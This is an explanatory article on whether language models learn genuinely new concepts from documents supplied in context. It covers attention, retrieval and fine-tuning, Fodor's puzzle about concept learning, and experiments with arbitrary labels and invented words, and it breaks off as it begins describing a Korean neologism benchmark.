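# Whether language models learn genuinely new concepts from reference documents supplied in context

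## How a language model uses a document it was never trained on

A language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it on a very large collection of writing, but users can also paste in documents that appeared after training ended, such as new dictionaries, grammars, statutes and manuals. It is an open question whether the model can then work with a concept that its training did not contain, or whether it can only look up facts in the pasted text and otherwise rely on what it learned in training. Researchers have studied the question with invented words, a language with almost no written record, artificial grammars and made-up legal systems.

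### Tokens, weights and the training cutoff

A language model handles text as tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The average number of words per token varies between models. *Models overview*, a guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, lists one million tokens as about 555,000 words for one model and about 750,000 for another. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence and repeats the calculation, so a long answer takes hundreds or thousands of repetitions.

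The calculation uses weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presents GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights. During training, software compares the model's prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. Grammar, facts and skills end up spread across the weights, with no separate entry for each. A frozen model is a trained model whose weights stay the same while people use it. Commercial models are normally frozen. In an earlier edition of its *Models overview*, for example, Anthropic guarantees that all copies of a model with the same date in their name are identical and "do not change".

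Stored knowledge is what a frozen model can produce from its weights alone. Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023) measure it in *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* with multiple-choice questions. A model's knowledge score is the share of questions it answers correctly, and they consider it to have some knowledge of a subject if the score exceeds chance, which is 1/L for questions with L options, or 25 percent with four. They acknowledge that the measure is imperfect, because a model that reasons well can beat chance by making educated guesses about facts it never learned.

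A model's stored knowledge stops at its training cutoff, the date of the latest material in its training data. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the documentation page for one of the company's models, lists a cutoff of April 30, 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists a cutoff of June 2026 and a release date of September 1, 2026, so that model was at least two months out of date at release. The cutoff is also not a sharp boundary. Anthropic distinguishes it from a "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date up to which a model's knowledge is most extensive. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the reliable knowledge cutoff was January 2025, six months before the training data cutoff of July 2025.

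A model may not have retained a document's content even if the document was published before the training cutoff, since, as Ovadia and colleagues point out, models often fail to retain facts that occur only rarely in the training data. A document written after the cutoff cannot have been in the training data, but that data may well have included most of what the document contains, because even a very new manual consists largely of ordinary words and familiar procedures.

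### How supplied text affects the answer

A model's context is all the text it receives with a request, including any documents, plus the tokens it has generated so far. In 2020, GPT-3's context could hold 2,048 tokens, or a few pages. The context of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can hold 1,050,000 tokens, enough for several books, with at most 922,000 for input and 128,000 for output.

The part of the model that connects a new token to this text is attention. Inside the model each token takes the form of a vector, a list of numbers. For the position at which the next token is due, the model computes a query vector q. For every token i already in the context it computes a key vector kᵢ and a value vector vᵢ. It then works out how much each token should count:

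share of token i = exp(q·kᵢ/√d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/√d)

Here d is the dimension of the key vectors, and the sum in the denominator makes the shares add up to one. The output is the average of the value vectors, weighted by these shares, so a token whose key closely matches the query contributes a lot and most others contribute almost nothing. The model repeats this operation in many successive layers. The matrices that turn tokens into queries, keys and values are part of the weights and are the same for every request, but the shares and the values depend on the text. Changing one figure in a pasted manual therefore changes the numbers the model computes but not its weights.

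*Supervised Learning with In-Context Prediction* (2025) gives a toy example with two sentences, about Harvey sliding on the slide and Martha swinging on the swing, followed by a third to be completed with the place where the two are playing. The expected word is "playground", which appears in neither of the first two sentences. Attention relates the unfinished sentence to the two complete ones, and the model's weights supply the knowledge needed to finish it.

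It would be a mistake to conclude that nothing resembling learning can happen because the weights stay fixed. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, show that running a transformer block (one layer of the standard design) with a context is mathematically equivalent to running it without the context on slightly altered weights. The core of the idea fits on one line. Suppose attention produces the vector a without the document and a + d with it, and the next step multiplies the result by a weight matrix W. Then

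W(a + d) = (W + ΔW)a, where ΔW = W d aᵀ / |a|²

because aᵀa equals |a|². The document has the same effect on this step as a small edit to W would have had. Nobody stores the edit, and it disappears with the context. The equivalence is a fact about the calculation, and it leaves open how much a model can acquire in this way.

### Three ways a document can help

Suppose a manufacturer releases a heating controller after a model's training cutoff, and a user pastes the manual into the context. The user first asks about error code E47. The manual lists E47 as a blocked drain, so the model only has to find that line and repeat it.

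Next the user wants to prepare the system for winter. The manual includes an instruction to bleed the radiators but no method. A model whose training data included plenty of home-repair guides can describe the method anyway. The document serves as a reminder, and the substance of the answer comes from what the model learned in training. This is common. Ovadia and colleagues observe that even in niche fields, documents are often supplied to "refresh" a model's memory, since its training already covered much of the subject.

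The last question concerns a feature that only this controller has. Each room receives ten points at midnight, and an hour of heating uses two. Any points left over at midnight go to the next room on a list, in addition to that room's own ten. The study comes after the bedroom on the list. If the bedroom is heated for three hours on the first day of use, how long can the study be heated on the second day? The answer, seven hours, does not appear in the manual or in anything written before the cutoff, so the model must work it out by applying a rule that is new to it.

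A correct answer looks the same in all three cases, so a test score alone can mislead. Someone who asks only about error codes will learn that the model can find things in a manual, but not whether it could run the points system.

Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CLBench-V*, use a similar division for documents that mix text and images. Their benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, has three levels: finding and combining evidence, applying new information with existing skills, and learning new knowledge such as a rule or procedure. It has no level for reminders because they chose tasks whose content lies largely outside what models absorb in training. The middle level is a useful addition. In one task, the model must calculate a company's return on equity, which is its net profit margin multiplied by its asset turnover and its equity multiplier. The formula is standard in finance textbooks,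 so only the figures are new, and using them requires much less learning than getting the formula from the report would.

The points system counts as a new rule under this scheme, although the model already knows how to do the subtraction and division it requires. Probably every realistic case mixes new and old in this way, since a rule has to use some words and operations that the model can already handle. Wei and colleagues also treat the levels as cumulative. A model that fails to find the relevant passage cannot apply it, so a wrong answer about the study may result from that failure and not from the difficulty of the rule.

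### Retrieval, in-context learning and fine-tuning

Giving a trained model knowledge it lacks is called knowledge injection. Ovadia and colleagues compare the options to three students facing an exam on an unfamiliar subject. The first has the textbook only during the exam, the second studied it beforehand but can't use it during the exam, and the third lost access to it when the teacher announced the exam. Supplying text when the model is used corresponds to the first student, and further training corresponds to the second.

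Retrieval, or retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) in full, means finding relevant passages in a collection and placing them in the context. In the version that Ovadia and colleagues describe, a separate embedding model converts every passage and the user's question into vectors, with similar vectors for text on similar subjects. The software ranks the passages by the dot product of their vectors with the question's vector and adds the top few to the question. If the manufacturer has forty manuals, a question about the study's heating hours should bring up the page on points. If an exception to the rule is on another page that ranks too low, the model will never receive it. Retrieval determines what enters the context but does not affect how well the model uses it. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) complain in *CL-bench* that tests in which models gather their own material rarely separate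 failures to find the right material from failures to use it. Larger contexts have made retrieval less necessary for a single manual, but it is still cheaper for big collections. OpenAI, for example, doubles its input price for requests above 272,000 input tokens.

In-context learning is a change in what a model can do that comes from its context rather than from a change to its weights. Brown and colleagues introduced the term in its current sense and described two nested loops. In the outer loop, training adjusts the weights over a huge variety of text. In the inner loop, a frozen model adapts to whatever task the context presents. They tested GPT-3 with an instruction alone (zero-shot), with one worked example (one-shot) and with as many examples as would fit, typically 10 to 100 (few-shot). Much of the later work uses the term only for learning from examples. Dou and colleagues use it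 this way and prefer "context learning" for acquiring knowledge from complex material such as a new product manual, whereas *Nested Learning* (2025) applies "in-context learning" to any adaptation to a given context. The broad sense fits the heating controller, whose manual may explain the points system without a single worked example. With the manual in its context, the model may be able to schedule the study's heating, but it loses that ability in a new conversation without the manual.

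Fine-tuning is further training that changes the weights of an already trained model. The manufacturer could continue the original training on the text of the manual, predicting one token after another, or it could write questions about the controller with correct answers and train on those. Brown and colleagues report that fine-tuning usually requires thousands to hundreds of thousands of such labelled examples per task. Afterwards the manual does not have to be supplied with each question, because whatever the model learned from it is stored in the weights. Fine-tuning can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which new training damages what the model had learned before. Developers try to limit this by making smaller adjustments than in the original training. Fine-tuning is also not always available. OpenAI does not support it for GPT-6 Astra, though it does support file search and web search,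 so customers who want that model to work from a new manual have to put the text into the context. Ovadia and colleagues found retrieval clearly more effective than fine-tuning on questions about recent events.

### Reasoning text

Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Researchers first got models to do this through prompting, a technique called chain of thought. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) shows two versions, one where the user supplies worked examples and one where a short instruction to reason is enough. Developers have since built step-by-step reasoning into the models themselves. GPT-6 Astra has five settings for reasoning effort, and Claude Fable 5.1 always has thinking on.

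A standard transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited number of calculations in sequence before it must produce a token. The question about the study takes several steps, and if the model has to answer at once, they must all fit into one pass through the layers. If it can write first, it can record that the bedroom's three hours used six points, leaving four. That line becomes part of the context, so the model can attend to it just as it attends to the manual. The next line adds the four points to the study's own ten, and the last divides fourteen by two.

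By writing out its reasoning, a model with frozen weights can build on results that were in neither its weights nor the document. It can also carry an early mistake forward, because the wrong line stays in the context. Written reasoning also makes the evidence harder to interpret. If a model succeeds only by copying out a rule and following it line by line, it has certainly used the document, but it may not have learned the concept in the way a person learns the rules of a game by playing it for a week.

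### Why the question is disputed

Brown and colleagues, whose paper made in-context learning famous, could not tell whether GPT-3 learned new tasks "from scratch" or recognised tasks it had met in training. They suspected a spectrum, with translation near the recognition end and made-up words near the other. Researchers still disagree. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes the examples in a prompt as activating the right part of the knowledge already in the weights, while Dherin and colleagues hold that models can pick up patterns absent from training, though by mechanisms that are still largely unknown. In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) devised experiments to separate the two possibilities, but conceded that what looks like learning a new mapping might be an advanced form of recognition. The disagreement is therefore partly about what should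 count as new and partly about what models can do. The answer matters when people rely on a model for anything more recent than its training. For example, an AI supervisor, which judges the outputs or actions of other AI systems, may have to apply a rulebook written after its training cutoff. Where the rules depart from what it learned in training, its verdicts depend on how well it can work from the rulebook.

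## What would count as learning a new concept

Long before language models existed, philosophers and psychologists disagreed about how people learn new concepts, and one influential argument is that people never learn them. Concept learning is hard to identify partly because a document can also supply facts and skills, and a test meant for one of the three can easily measure another.

### Facts, concepts and skills

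Suppose a dictionary defines the invented word *brall* as a loan that becomes a gift if the lender moves house before the borrower has repaid it. Ana lends Ben 200 euros as a brall on 1 January.

A fact is a single piece of information, such as the date of Ana's loan. A model can repeat the date without knowing what a brall is. A concept is a category or rule that applies to any number of cases and can be used in further thoughts. Rule and Piantadosi (2025), in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, review the work of the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who described a concept as roughly a mental representation of a property, corresponding to a sentence with a gap, such as "X is a dog". On that account, someone who has the concept of a brall can think "X is a brall" about all sorts of loans. A skill is the ability to carry out a procedure reliably. Keeping the accounts of a club whose members make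 each other dozens of bralls and often move house would be a skill, and a person who understands bralls might still be bad at it.

The easiest test is to ask what a brall is, but a model can pass by copying the entry. A harder test is to ask it to sort cases that the entry does not state. If Ben moves in March and Ana stays, Ben still owes the money, because only the lender's move matters. If Ana moves a week after Ben has repaid her, she keeps the money, because there was no loan left to become a gift. If Ben had repaid only 50 euros before she moved, the entry leaves it unclear whether he gets them back, and a model that understands the entry should notice that.

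The rule could also have an exception, so that a move into the borrower's own home does not count. If Ana moves in with Ben in May, he still owes her 200 euros. When she moves out to her own flat in August, the loan becomes a gift. A model that has only linked the word "brall" with the idea that the debt ends when the lender moves will get the May case wrong, and one that treats the exception as permanently cancelling the rule will get the August case wrong.

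The hardest test adds a second invented word. A *selk* is a gift that the recipient must pass on to someone else within a year, and among Ana's friends every gift is a selk. If Ana makes her loan on 1 January and moves to a new flat on 1 June, Ben has until 1 June of the following year to pass the money on, because the loan becomes a gift only when she moves. Neither entry contains this deadline, so the model has to combine the two definitions to work it out. A model that answers 1 January has used both definitions but wrongly counted the year from the date of the loan.

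### Four conditions

A model can reasonably count as having learned a new concept from a document if it meets four conditions:

- Absence: the concept was not in its training data.
- Dependence: the model succeeds because of the document and would fail without it.
- Transfer: it can apply the concept to cases that the document does not state.
- Combination: it can use the concept together with other knowledge, including other new concepts.

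Absence and dependence concern where the ability came from. A model that had read about bralls in training could work out the selk deadline without learning anything from the dictionary. Transfer and combination concern what the model acquired. A model that finds the date of Ana's loan in a new document relies on that document but learns only a fact.

All four conditions are matters of degree. People who have just read a definition make mistakes too, so a careful human reader with the same page is a better standard than a perfect score. The conditions don't include retention, because a frozen model loses the concept of a brall when the conversation ends, and requiring retention would rule out learning by definition.

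### Making sure that a concept is new

Developers rarely publish their training data, so researchers usually have to find or make material that could not have been in it. The simplest choice is a document written after the training cutoff, though much of its content may be older. A statute passed in July, for instance, may have been published as a bill the previous autumn. The material may also be unsuitable for testing later models, which may have been trained on it.

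Fictional documents avoid the problem of earlier drafts. For *REPLIQA*, Monteiro, Noël and colleagues (2024) hired a company whose writers invented 17,954 documents of about 1,000 words each. The writers used random name generators and similar tools to avoid accidental references to real people and places. Other workers wrote five questions for each document that were meant to be unanswerable without it. The researchers sent a fifth of the collection to commercial models for testing in May 2024, and from then on treated that part as potentially leaked. They scheduled the rest for release in stages up to June 2025, so a model with a later training cutoff may have trained on the whole collection.

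Fiction supplies new facts more easily than new concepts. One REPLIQA document describes a ransomware attack on the invented Greenfield University, and one question about it is which incident showed the role of insiders in security breaches. The university is new, but the concepts of ransomware, universities and insiders are not. Monteiro and colleagues found that all the models they compared did significantly better on TriviaQA, an older set of questions about real subjects, than on REPLIQA. They suggested that models might be relying on memory more than on reading. That is plausible, but the two sets also differ in their documents and in how people wrote the questions, so the gap does not measure how much memory contributed.

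Another method is to alter real information. For some of their tasks, Dou and colleagues had experts change historical events, scientific definitions or technical specifications. If a document gives a changed definition and the model answers with the standard one, it has clearly fallen back on stored knowledge. But failure may then reflect interference from the original rather than difficulty learning the new version, and if only one detail has changed, the model may need to learn little to succeed.

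A language with almost no written record is more thoroughly new, since its vocabulary, word order and word endings may all be unfamiliar to the model. But linguists often publish descriptions of such languages online in English, neighbouring languages may share words with them, and the model already understands notions such as plural and past tense.

The most direct method is to remove every text on a subject from the training data and train a model on what remains. Researchers then have a good idea of what the model was trained on. Training is expensive, so they can usually afford this only with small models, whose failures may not carry over to large ones. Filters also miss texts that describe the same idea in other words. A very strict filter removes too much, because a model that has seen no text about loans with conditions might not understand the brall entry at all.

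None of these methods can guarantee that an idea is absent from the training data. Some employers make loans that they forgive if the employee stays for a certain number of years. A model that knows about such loans already has most of what it needs to learn the concept of a "brall", even if no training text contains the word. It therefore makes more sense to ask how far a concept is from anything in the training data than whether it is new.

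### Testing dependence

The no-document baseline is the model's score on the same questions without the document. It shows how much the model can get right from stored knowledge, leaked answers or lucky guesses. Dou and colleagues checked their benchmark this way and found that a model solved under 1 percent of the tasks without the documents.

A high baseline can make the effect of the entry look small. Suppose a test has 100 cases like Ana's and asks each time whether the borrower still owes the money. The right answer is yes in 70 cases and no in 30. Without the entry, a model may take a brall for an ordinary loan and always answer yes, which gives it 70 percent. With the entry, it scores 90 percent. If the original 70 answers are still right, the model has gone from 0 to 20 correct on the 30 cases where the definition makes a difference, so those cases are worth reporting separately.

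A low baseline also does not show whether a model applied the definition or only found a line in the document. Questions about the date of Ana's loan would have a baseline near zero too, and a model could answer them by finding the date. A stricter check is to change the document and ask the same questions again. If a second version of the entry makes the borrower's move decisive instead of the lender's, a model that is using the definition should change its answers in exactly the cases where the two versions lead to different results.

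### Fodor's argument against concept learning

The brall entry consists entirely of words that the reader already understands. Fodor thought that this was true of any definition that a learner could use, and he took it as a reason to deny that people learn concepts at all. He first made the case in *The Language of Thought* (1975). Niyogi and Snedeker (2005), in *Solutions to Fodor's Puzzle of Concept Acquisition*, provide the transcript of a symposium where he went through it again in three steps:

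1. Learning a concept means forming hypotheses about it and confirming one of them.
2. Nobody can learn a primitive concept, meaning one that is not built from other concepts, in this way, because the hypothesis would already have to contain it.
3. Most concepts are primitive.

It follows that most concepts are not learned. Rule and Piantadosi illustrate the kind of learning Fodor had in mind with a standard laboratory task. Participants see objects of various sizes, colours and shapes and have to work out which are "daxes". A dax is anything small or red. To test that hypothesis, participants must already have the concepts of small, red and "or", so they learn only which of the combinations they could already form matches the word.

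The concept of a brall is not primitive, so on this version it might still be learnable. Fodor wavered over whether concepts built from others can be learned. In 1981 he allowed that such a concept might at first be available only as a hypothesis to test, not for use in memory or reasoning, and that confirming the hypothesis could then count as learning the concept. He ended that paper by admitting, "I am not convinced myself."

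His 2005 version closes this gap. He dropped the claim that most concepts are primitive and relied instead on the claims that anyone who can think about a property already has the concept of it, and that forming a hypothesis about a concept involves thinking about the property. In his example, a person learning that a bachelor is an unmarried man has to think about being an unmarried man, and anyone who can do that already has the concept. By the same reasoning, anyone who can understand the dictionary entry can already think about loans that turn into gifts when the lender moves, so the entry adds only a name.

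Fodor was writing about people, but Rule and Piantadosi point out that his argument extends to statistical models. A neural network's design determines which weights it could have, and training only selects among them. The argument applies even more strongly to a frozen model, because its weights determine in advance how it would respond to any document.

### Replies to Fodor

The premise that all learning is hypothesis testing is the easiest to attack. Someone who looks up "brall" normally accepts the dictionary's definition without weighing alternatives. *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought* (Carey, 2014) gives examples of animals that learn without choosing between hypotheses. Indigo buntings, which migrate by the stars, learn as nestlings where north is by registering the point around which the stars rotate. When researchers made a planetarium sky rotate around a different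 point, the birds later used that point as north.

This reply is not enough to show that the brall is a new concept, because the entry combines old concepts whether or not the reader tests anything. Carey therefore also denies that every new concept has to be a logical combination of old ones. Her main example is how children learn number words, through a process she calls Quinean bootstrapping after the philosopher W. V. Quine. Shortly after their second birthday, many children can recite "one, two, three, four", but the words mean no more to them than "a, b, c, d". They learn what "one" means, then "two" some seven to nine months later, then "three" and "four". At some point a child notices that when she counts three things, the last word she says is the word she already uses for three things. She matches the order of the words to the order of sets that grow by one, and concludes that each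 word on the list stands for one more than the word before.

After this, "seven" has an exact meaning for her. According to Carey, none of her earlier ways of representing number could have expressed that meaning. Infants can track only about three individual objects and can estimate larger quantities only roughly, and the grammar of a language like English marks only the difference between one and many.

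Georges Rey, a philosopher who defends Fodor's position, replied that the child possessed the concept all along and merely became able to use it. Carey calls this sense of possession "unproblematic, but empty", since nobody denies that people had the potential to acquire the concepts they end up with. Piantadosi and colleagues built a computer program that learned the number words up to "ten" by combining logical operations with ready-made concepts of one to four, after considering more than 11,000 hypotheses. Carey concedes that if children had such resources from the start, learning to count would not enable them to express anything new in principle. She doubts that they learn this way, but acknowledges that researchers know very little about infants' logical abilities.

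Bootstrapping is most relevant to documents whose terms get their meaning largely from one another, as mass, force and acceleration do in physics. A reader of such a document only partly understands several terms at first and has to work out their meanings together. The brall entry differs because the reader understands every word of it from the start.

Rule and Piantadosi accept that learning does not increase what a mind can express in principle, but argue that it shouldn't be required to. Some very simple systems can carry out any possible computation if they have enough time and memory, a property called Turing universality. If human minds have this property, as Rule and Piantadosi believe, then learning cannot add to what they can express in principle, and no learner with the property could meet Fodor's standard.

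Learning can change how much a mind can do with limited resources. Rule and Piantadosi imagine a mind that can combine at most five symbols at a time, so it can't think a thought that needs six. If it groups three of the symbols under one name and the other three under another, which psychologists call chunking, it can express the same thought with two. Similarly, once a reader has a word for bralls, the question of when a brall becomes a selk is short enough to think about easily. It is less clear that a language model gains in the same way from a pasted definition, since it may have to go back to the entry and spell out the conditions for every case, which would save little effort.

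Being able to think of something is also different from being able to do so reliably. In *Don't trust Fodor's guide in Monte Carlo* (2023), Deigan considers learners who generate hypotheses at random. Such a learner may hit on the right hypothesis by luck, without having been able to produce it at will, so confirming it can give the learner something new. A document removes the luck, but the distinction still applies. Before seeing the entry, a model might have been able to describe a brall, in the sense that some sequence of tokens would have done so, but have had almost no chance of producing that description when it was relevant. Rule and Piantadosi similarly stress that picking out one computation from a vast number requires information. For instance, choosing one rule from 1,024 equally likely ones takes 10 bits (log₂ 1,024). The document can provide those bits even if the model could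 already represent all 1,024 rules.

Alan Turing anticipated much of this in 1950, when he asked how a machine with fixed rules could learn. He answered that the rules that change are more modest ones, "claiming only an ephemeral validity". Similarly, a document can change how a frozen model responds, but only while the document is in context.

Fodor therefore seems right that learning a concept does not extend what someone can express, but wrong that new concepts cannot be learned. The brall entry does not let anyone express a thought they could not have spelled out before, but it can make a particular combination of old ideas available for use. Absence from training should therefore mean that the model lacked the combination, since the parts will nearly always be familiar. Fodor would still have objected to the other conditions, because he thought that sorting things correctly is only a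 sign of having a concept, not what it is to have one. A sign is enough for testing a model, provided that the model could not easily sort correctly without the concept.

### Recognising a task or learning it

Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learned tasks from the examples in its prompt or only recognised them. This question is a version of Fodor's problem.

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested whether models learn a task from the examples in a prompt by replacing the examples' correct labels with random ones. In sentiment analysis, for instance, a prompt usually contains reviews labelled positive or negative, followed by a review without a label. They tested six models with up to 175 billion weights on 26 sets of classification and multiple-choice questions, normally with 16 examples per prompt. Random labels generally lowered scores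 by only 0 to 5 percentage points, and the models still did much better than with no examples. The kind of text in the examples and the range of possible labels did matter. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences lowered some models' scores by 3 to 16 points. The models evidently used the examples to identify the task and relied on their training to do it.

Pan and colleagues turned this into a distinction between task recognition and task learning. In task recognition, the model uses the inputs and the labels but not the way they are paired. For a new input x and examples (x₁, y₁) to (xₖ, yₖ), the probability of a label y then satisfies

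p(y | x, the pairs) = p(y | x, the inputs x₁…xₖ, the labels y₁…yₖ)

Task learning means learning a new mapping from the input-label pairs in the prompt. Pan and colleagues isolated task recognition by using random labels, as Min and colleagues had. They isolated task learning by removing the instructions and replacing the labels with arbitrary numbers, letters or symbols, changing the assignment with each prompt. The pairs were then the only way for a model to learn that, for example, 1 meant a favourable review.

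They tried both random and arbitrary labels on 16 datasets with the GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT model families. Scores with random labels were well above chance even for models with 350 million weights, and hardly rose with larger models or more examples. Scores with arbitrary labels rose with both. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 model and an OPT model with 66 billion weights did as well with arbitrary labels as with the ordinary, correct ones. The improvement was smaller on harder tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. Min and colleagues had done most of their experiments on models with at most 13 billion weights, which helps explain why they saw so little sign of learning.

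A tougher test is to reverse the labels in the examples, so that every favourable review is marked negative. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) reports such a test, scored by the original labels, so a model that follows the examples should fall below 50 percent. One OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, fell from 90.3 percent to 22.5. Reversing every answer would have brought it to 9.7 percent, so it followed the examples most of the time. The GPT-3 models fell only to about chance, which means they stopped relying on the labels' usual meanings but did not adopt the reversed ones.

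Lu and colleagues also compared Google's PaLM models with versions fine-tuned to follow instructions. The fine-tuned versions were better at learning arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar", but worse at accepting reversed ones. An ordinary PaLM model scored as low as 31 percent with reversed labels, while none of the fine-tuned versions fell below chance. This is worrying for anyone who wants a model to follow a document that contradicts its training, because the models people normally use have had this kind of fine-tuning. The result may not be general, however, because text-davinci-002, which Lu and colleagues list in OpenAI's instruction-trained InstructGPT family, accepted the reversal fairly well.

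Later work made the contrast less stark. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports tests of LLaMA and Falcon models with as many examples as would fit in the context. The examples had an effect, but the models usually still performed significantly worse with reversed labels than with ordinary ones, so the influence of training persisted. *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2024) treats task recognition and task learning as abilities that compete during training, and proposes ways to measure the competition. Few researchers would now claim that models only recognize tasks or only learn them. The exact percentages matter less than they did, since these models came out in 2023 or earlier and typically had to give a label without first writing out any reasoning.

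More fundamentally, a model may succeed with arbitrary labels without learning a new concept. *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?* (2024) presents the task as two steps that a model may already have mastered. The model judges whether the new review is favourable, as it learned to do in training, and then copies the label from an example of the same sort. The researchers built a numerical version of this task. Their model had to estimate a hidden vector w from the examples, calculate w·x for a new input x, and copy the label of an earlier example whose own product, multiplied by 0.4 and rounded down, gave the same whole number. They concluded that success with arbitrary labels may not show a real ability to go beyond the training data.

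On this view, learning that "foo" means a favourable review is like learning the word "brall" after years of making such loans without a name for them. A convincing test needs a rule that matches no category the model already uses, so that the model cannot simply relabel one. The brall with its exception comes closer to this than "foo" does, because a model that treats it as an ordinary loan, or as a loan that always ends when the lender moves, will get predictable cases wrong.

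## New words learned from a definition or a few uses

The definition of a single word is the smallest document that could teach a concept. When OpenAI's researchers introduced GPT-3 in 2020, they presented six made-up words, each with a definition and a sentence using it. They wrote the definitions and the first sentence, and GPT-3 wrote the other five sentences in one continuous session, without retries. The researchers judged every sentence correct or at least plausible. A "Gigamuru" was a type of Japanese musical instrument, and GPT-3 wrote about someone who had received one from an uncle and loved to play it at home. For "screeg", which meant to swing a sword at something, the model produced a past tense, "screeghed".

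Sentences like these show little about what GPT-3 had learned. The one about the Gigamuru would work just as well with "violin", so the model needed only the words "musical instrument" from the definition. Similarly, someone who thinks a brall is an ordinary loan could correctly write "Ana gave Ben a brall of 200 euros." A better test uses questions whose answers are right or wrong according to the definition.

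### Puzzles that turn on one word

*WinoDict* (Eisenschlos, Cole and colleagues, 2022) builds such questions from existing pronoun puzzles. In one, city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they feared violence", and the reader has to decide who "they" are. The answer is the councilmen, but it becomes the demonstrators if "feared" changes to "advocated". The researchers replaced the word that determines the answer with an invented one and added a definition. "Feared" became "plested", and to plest meant to be scared of something or want to avoid it. They made 496 of these puzzles, taking the definitions from WordNet, a dictionary database, and assembling the new words from letter sequences that occur in English.

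The models did not have to write an answer. The researchers put each candidate in the pronoun's place and compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the rest of the text:

ln P(rest + definition | opening with "the city councilmen") − ln P(rest + definition | opening with "the demonstrators")

If the result is positive, the model is counted as choosing the councilmen. The definition comes at the end because models did better that way. The calculation therefore measures how well the definition fits a sentence the model has already processed, which is different from looking a word up before reading on.

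The best model was Google's PaLM with 540 billion weights, which received five solved puzzles before each new one. With the invented words, it got 78.6 percent right on puzzles from the Winograd Schema Challenge, the original collection, and 68.5 percent on those from WinoGrande, a larger one. With the ordinary English words, it scored 95.6 and 85.8 percent. Ten volunteers scored 91.7 and 83.3 percent on the versions with invented words. Without the definitions, PaLM scored 52 percent on both sets, where guessing would give 50, so its success depended on the definitions. The three smaller versions of GPT-3 stayed close to chance even with the definitions.

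When the definition came first, as it would in a pasted glossary, PaLM's scores fell to 72.2 and 62.7 percent. That drop probably has little to do with learning, because putting a definition at the start of the ordinary Winograd puzzles, where the model had no new word to learn, also lowered its score by about 10 points.

A more serious problem is that "plest" is only a new name for fear. A model could work out which English word the definition describes, substitute it for "plest" and solve the original puzzle. When Eisenschlos and colleagues gave PaLM a synonym instead of the definition, it scored 88.4 and 78.2 percent, so substitution is easier when the familiar word is supplied. They also wrote twenty puzzles around meanings that have no single English word, such as wearing a piece of clothing for the first time (*estrenar* in Spanish). PaLM got 76 percent right with five examples, about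 the same as before, which they took to suggest that models do not rely on finding the English equivalent. The evidence is thin, since 76 percent of twenty puzzles is about 15, and guessing would give 10.

### Familiar words with new meanings

In a variant of the test, Eisenschlos and colleagues attached the new definitions to existing English words. PaLM's scores fell to 75.6 and 60.4 percent, 3 and 8 points below its scores with invented words. They concluded that the words' usual forms distracted the model. Without the definitions, PaLM scored about 50 percent, so the old meanings did not systematically favour the wrong answers. The old meanings interfered even though they were mostly irrelevant to the puzzle.

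*MAGNIFICO* (Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2023) deliberately varied the old meaning. Models had to turn English questions into SQL, a standard language for querying databases. In one task, the prompt defines "overpaid" as having a salary above 30,000, and the model must write a query for all the information about overpaid employees hired before a certain date. The query must include that salary limit. Software then runs the query and compares its output with the correct output, so a query that looks right but returns the wrong result gets no credit.

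The benchmark covers 24 new meanings. Some, like the salary limit, only add a filter to the query, while others change its structure. If "prevalent" means most frequent, for example, a question about students with the prevalent major requires a second query that counts the students in each major. A few meanings are so arbitrary that no ordinary word could already express them. One, which the researchers called a "requirement-id", is a course's number multiplied by its prerequisite's number.

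They tested 18 of the meanings with three kinds of word: a plausible English word, a random string of letters, and an English word whose usual meaning runs contrary to the new one. To separate learning the word from skill at SQL, they compared each model with itself:

relative performance = 100 × min(accuracy with the new word / accuracy with the meaning spelled out, 1)

If a model answers 60 percent of the questions correctly when they mention salaries above 30,000, and 48 percent when they mention overpaid employees, its relative performance is 80.

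Most of the models could use a new meaning after a one-line description, and the larger ones did better. On a subset with eight meanings, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 91 with plausible words and 86 with random strings. The models generally did best with plausible words, worse with random strings, and worst with contrary words. A familiar word can therefore be easier than an invented one if its usual meaning is close to the new one. Part of the advantage may come from guessing, because "overpaid" already suggests a high salary and a model needs the description only for the limit of 30,000.

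Plausible words lost their advantage over random strings when the description appeared briefly near the start of a conversation of at least 2,000 tokens. GPT-3.5-Turbo's score fell from 91 to 85 with plausible words and rose from 86 to 88 with random strings. StarCoder, a model trained mainly on program code, dropped from 79 to 69 with plausible words and stayed at 81 with random strings. Patel and colleagues suggest that models may give less weight to the explanation of a word that already seems normal. This is a concern for contracts and statutes, which often define ordinary words at the beginning and use them many pages later.

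The hardest questions contained two new meanings, which tests combination, one of the four conditions for learning a concept. Every model did worse on these than on questions with one new meaning. In the main comparison, GPT-3.5-Turbo was well ahead of StarCoder, and the rest could barely do the task. These models date from 2023 or earlier and had to produce their queries without first writing out their reasoning, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do with two definitions.

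### Korean words from before and after the cutoff

People keep coining words after a model's training data ends. In *KoAGE*, Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026) collected 4,271 new Korean words and expressions and determined the year each first appeared. One is *gapbunssa*, a sudden awkward silence, which combines one syllable from each of three words. The researchers tested 21 models with training cutoffs between September 2021 and March 2026, and classified each word as old or new relative to each model's cutoff.

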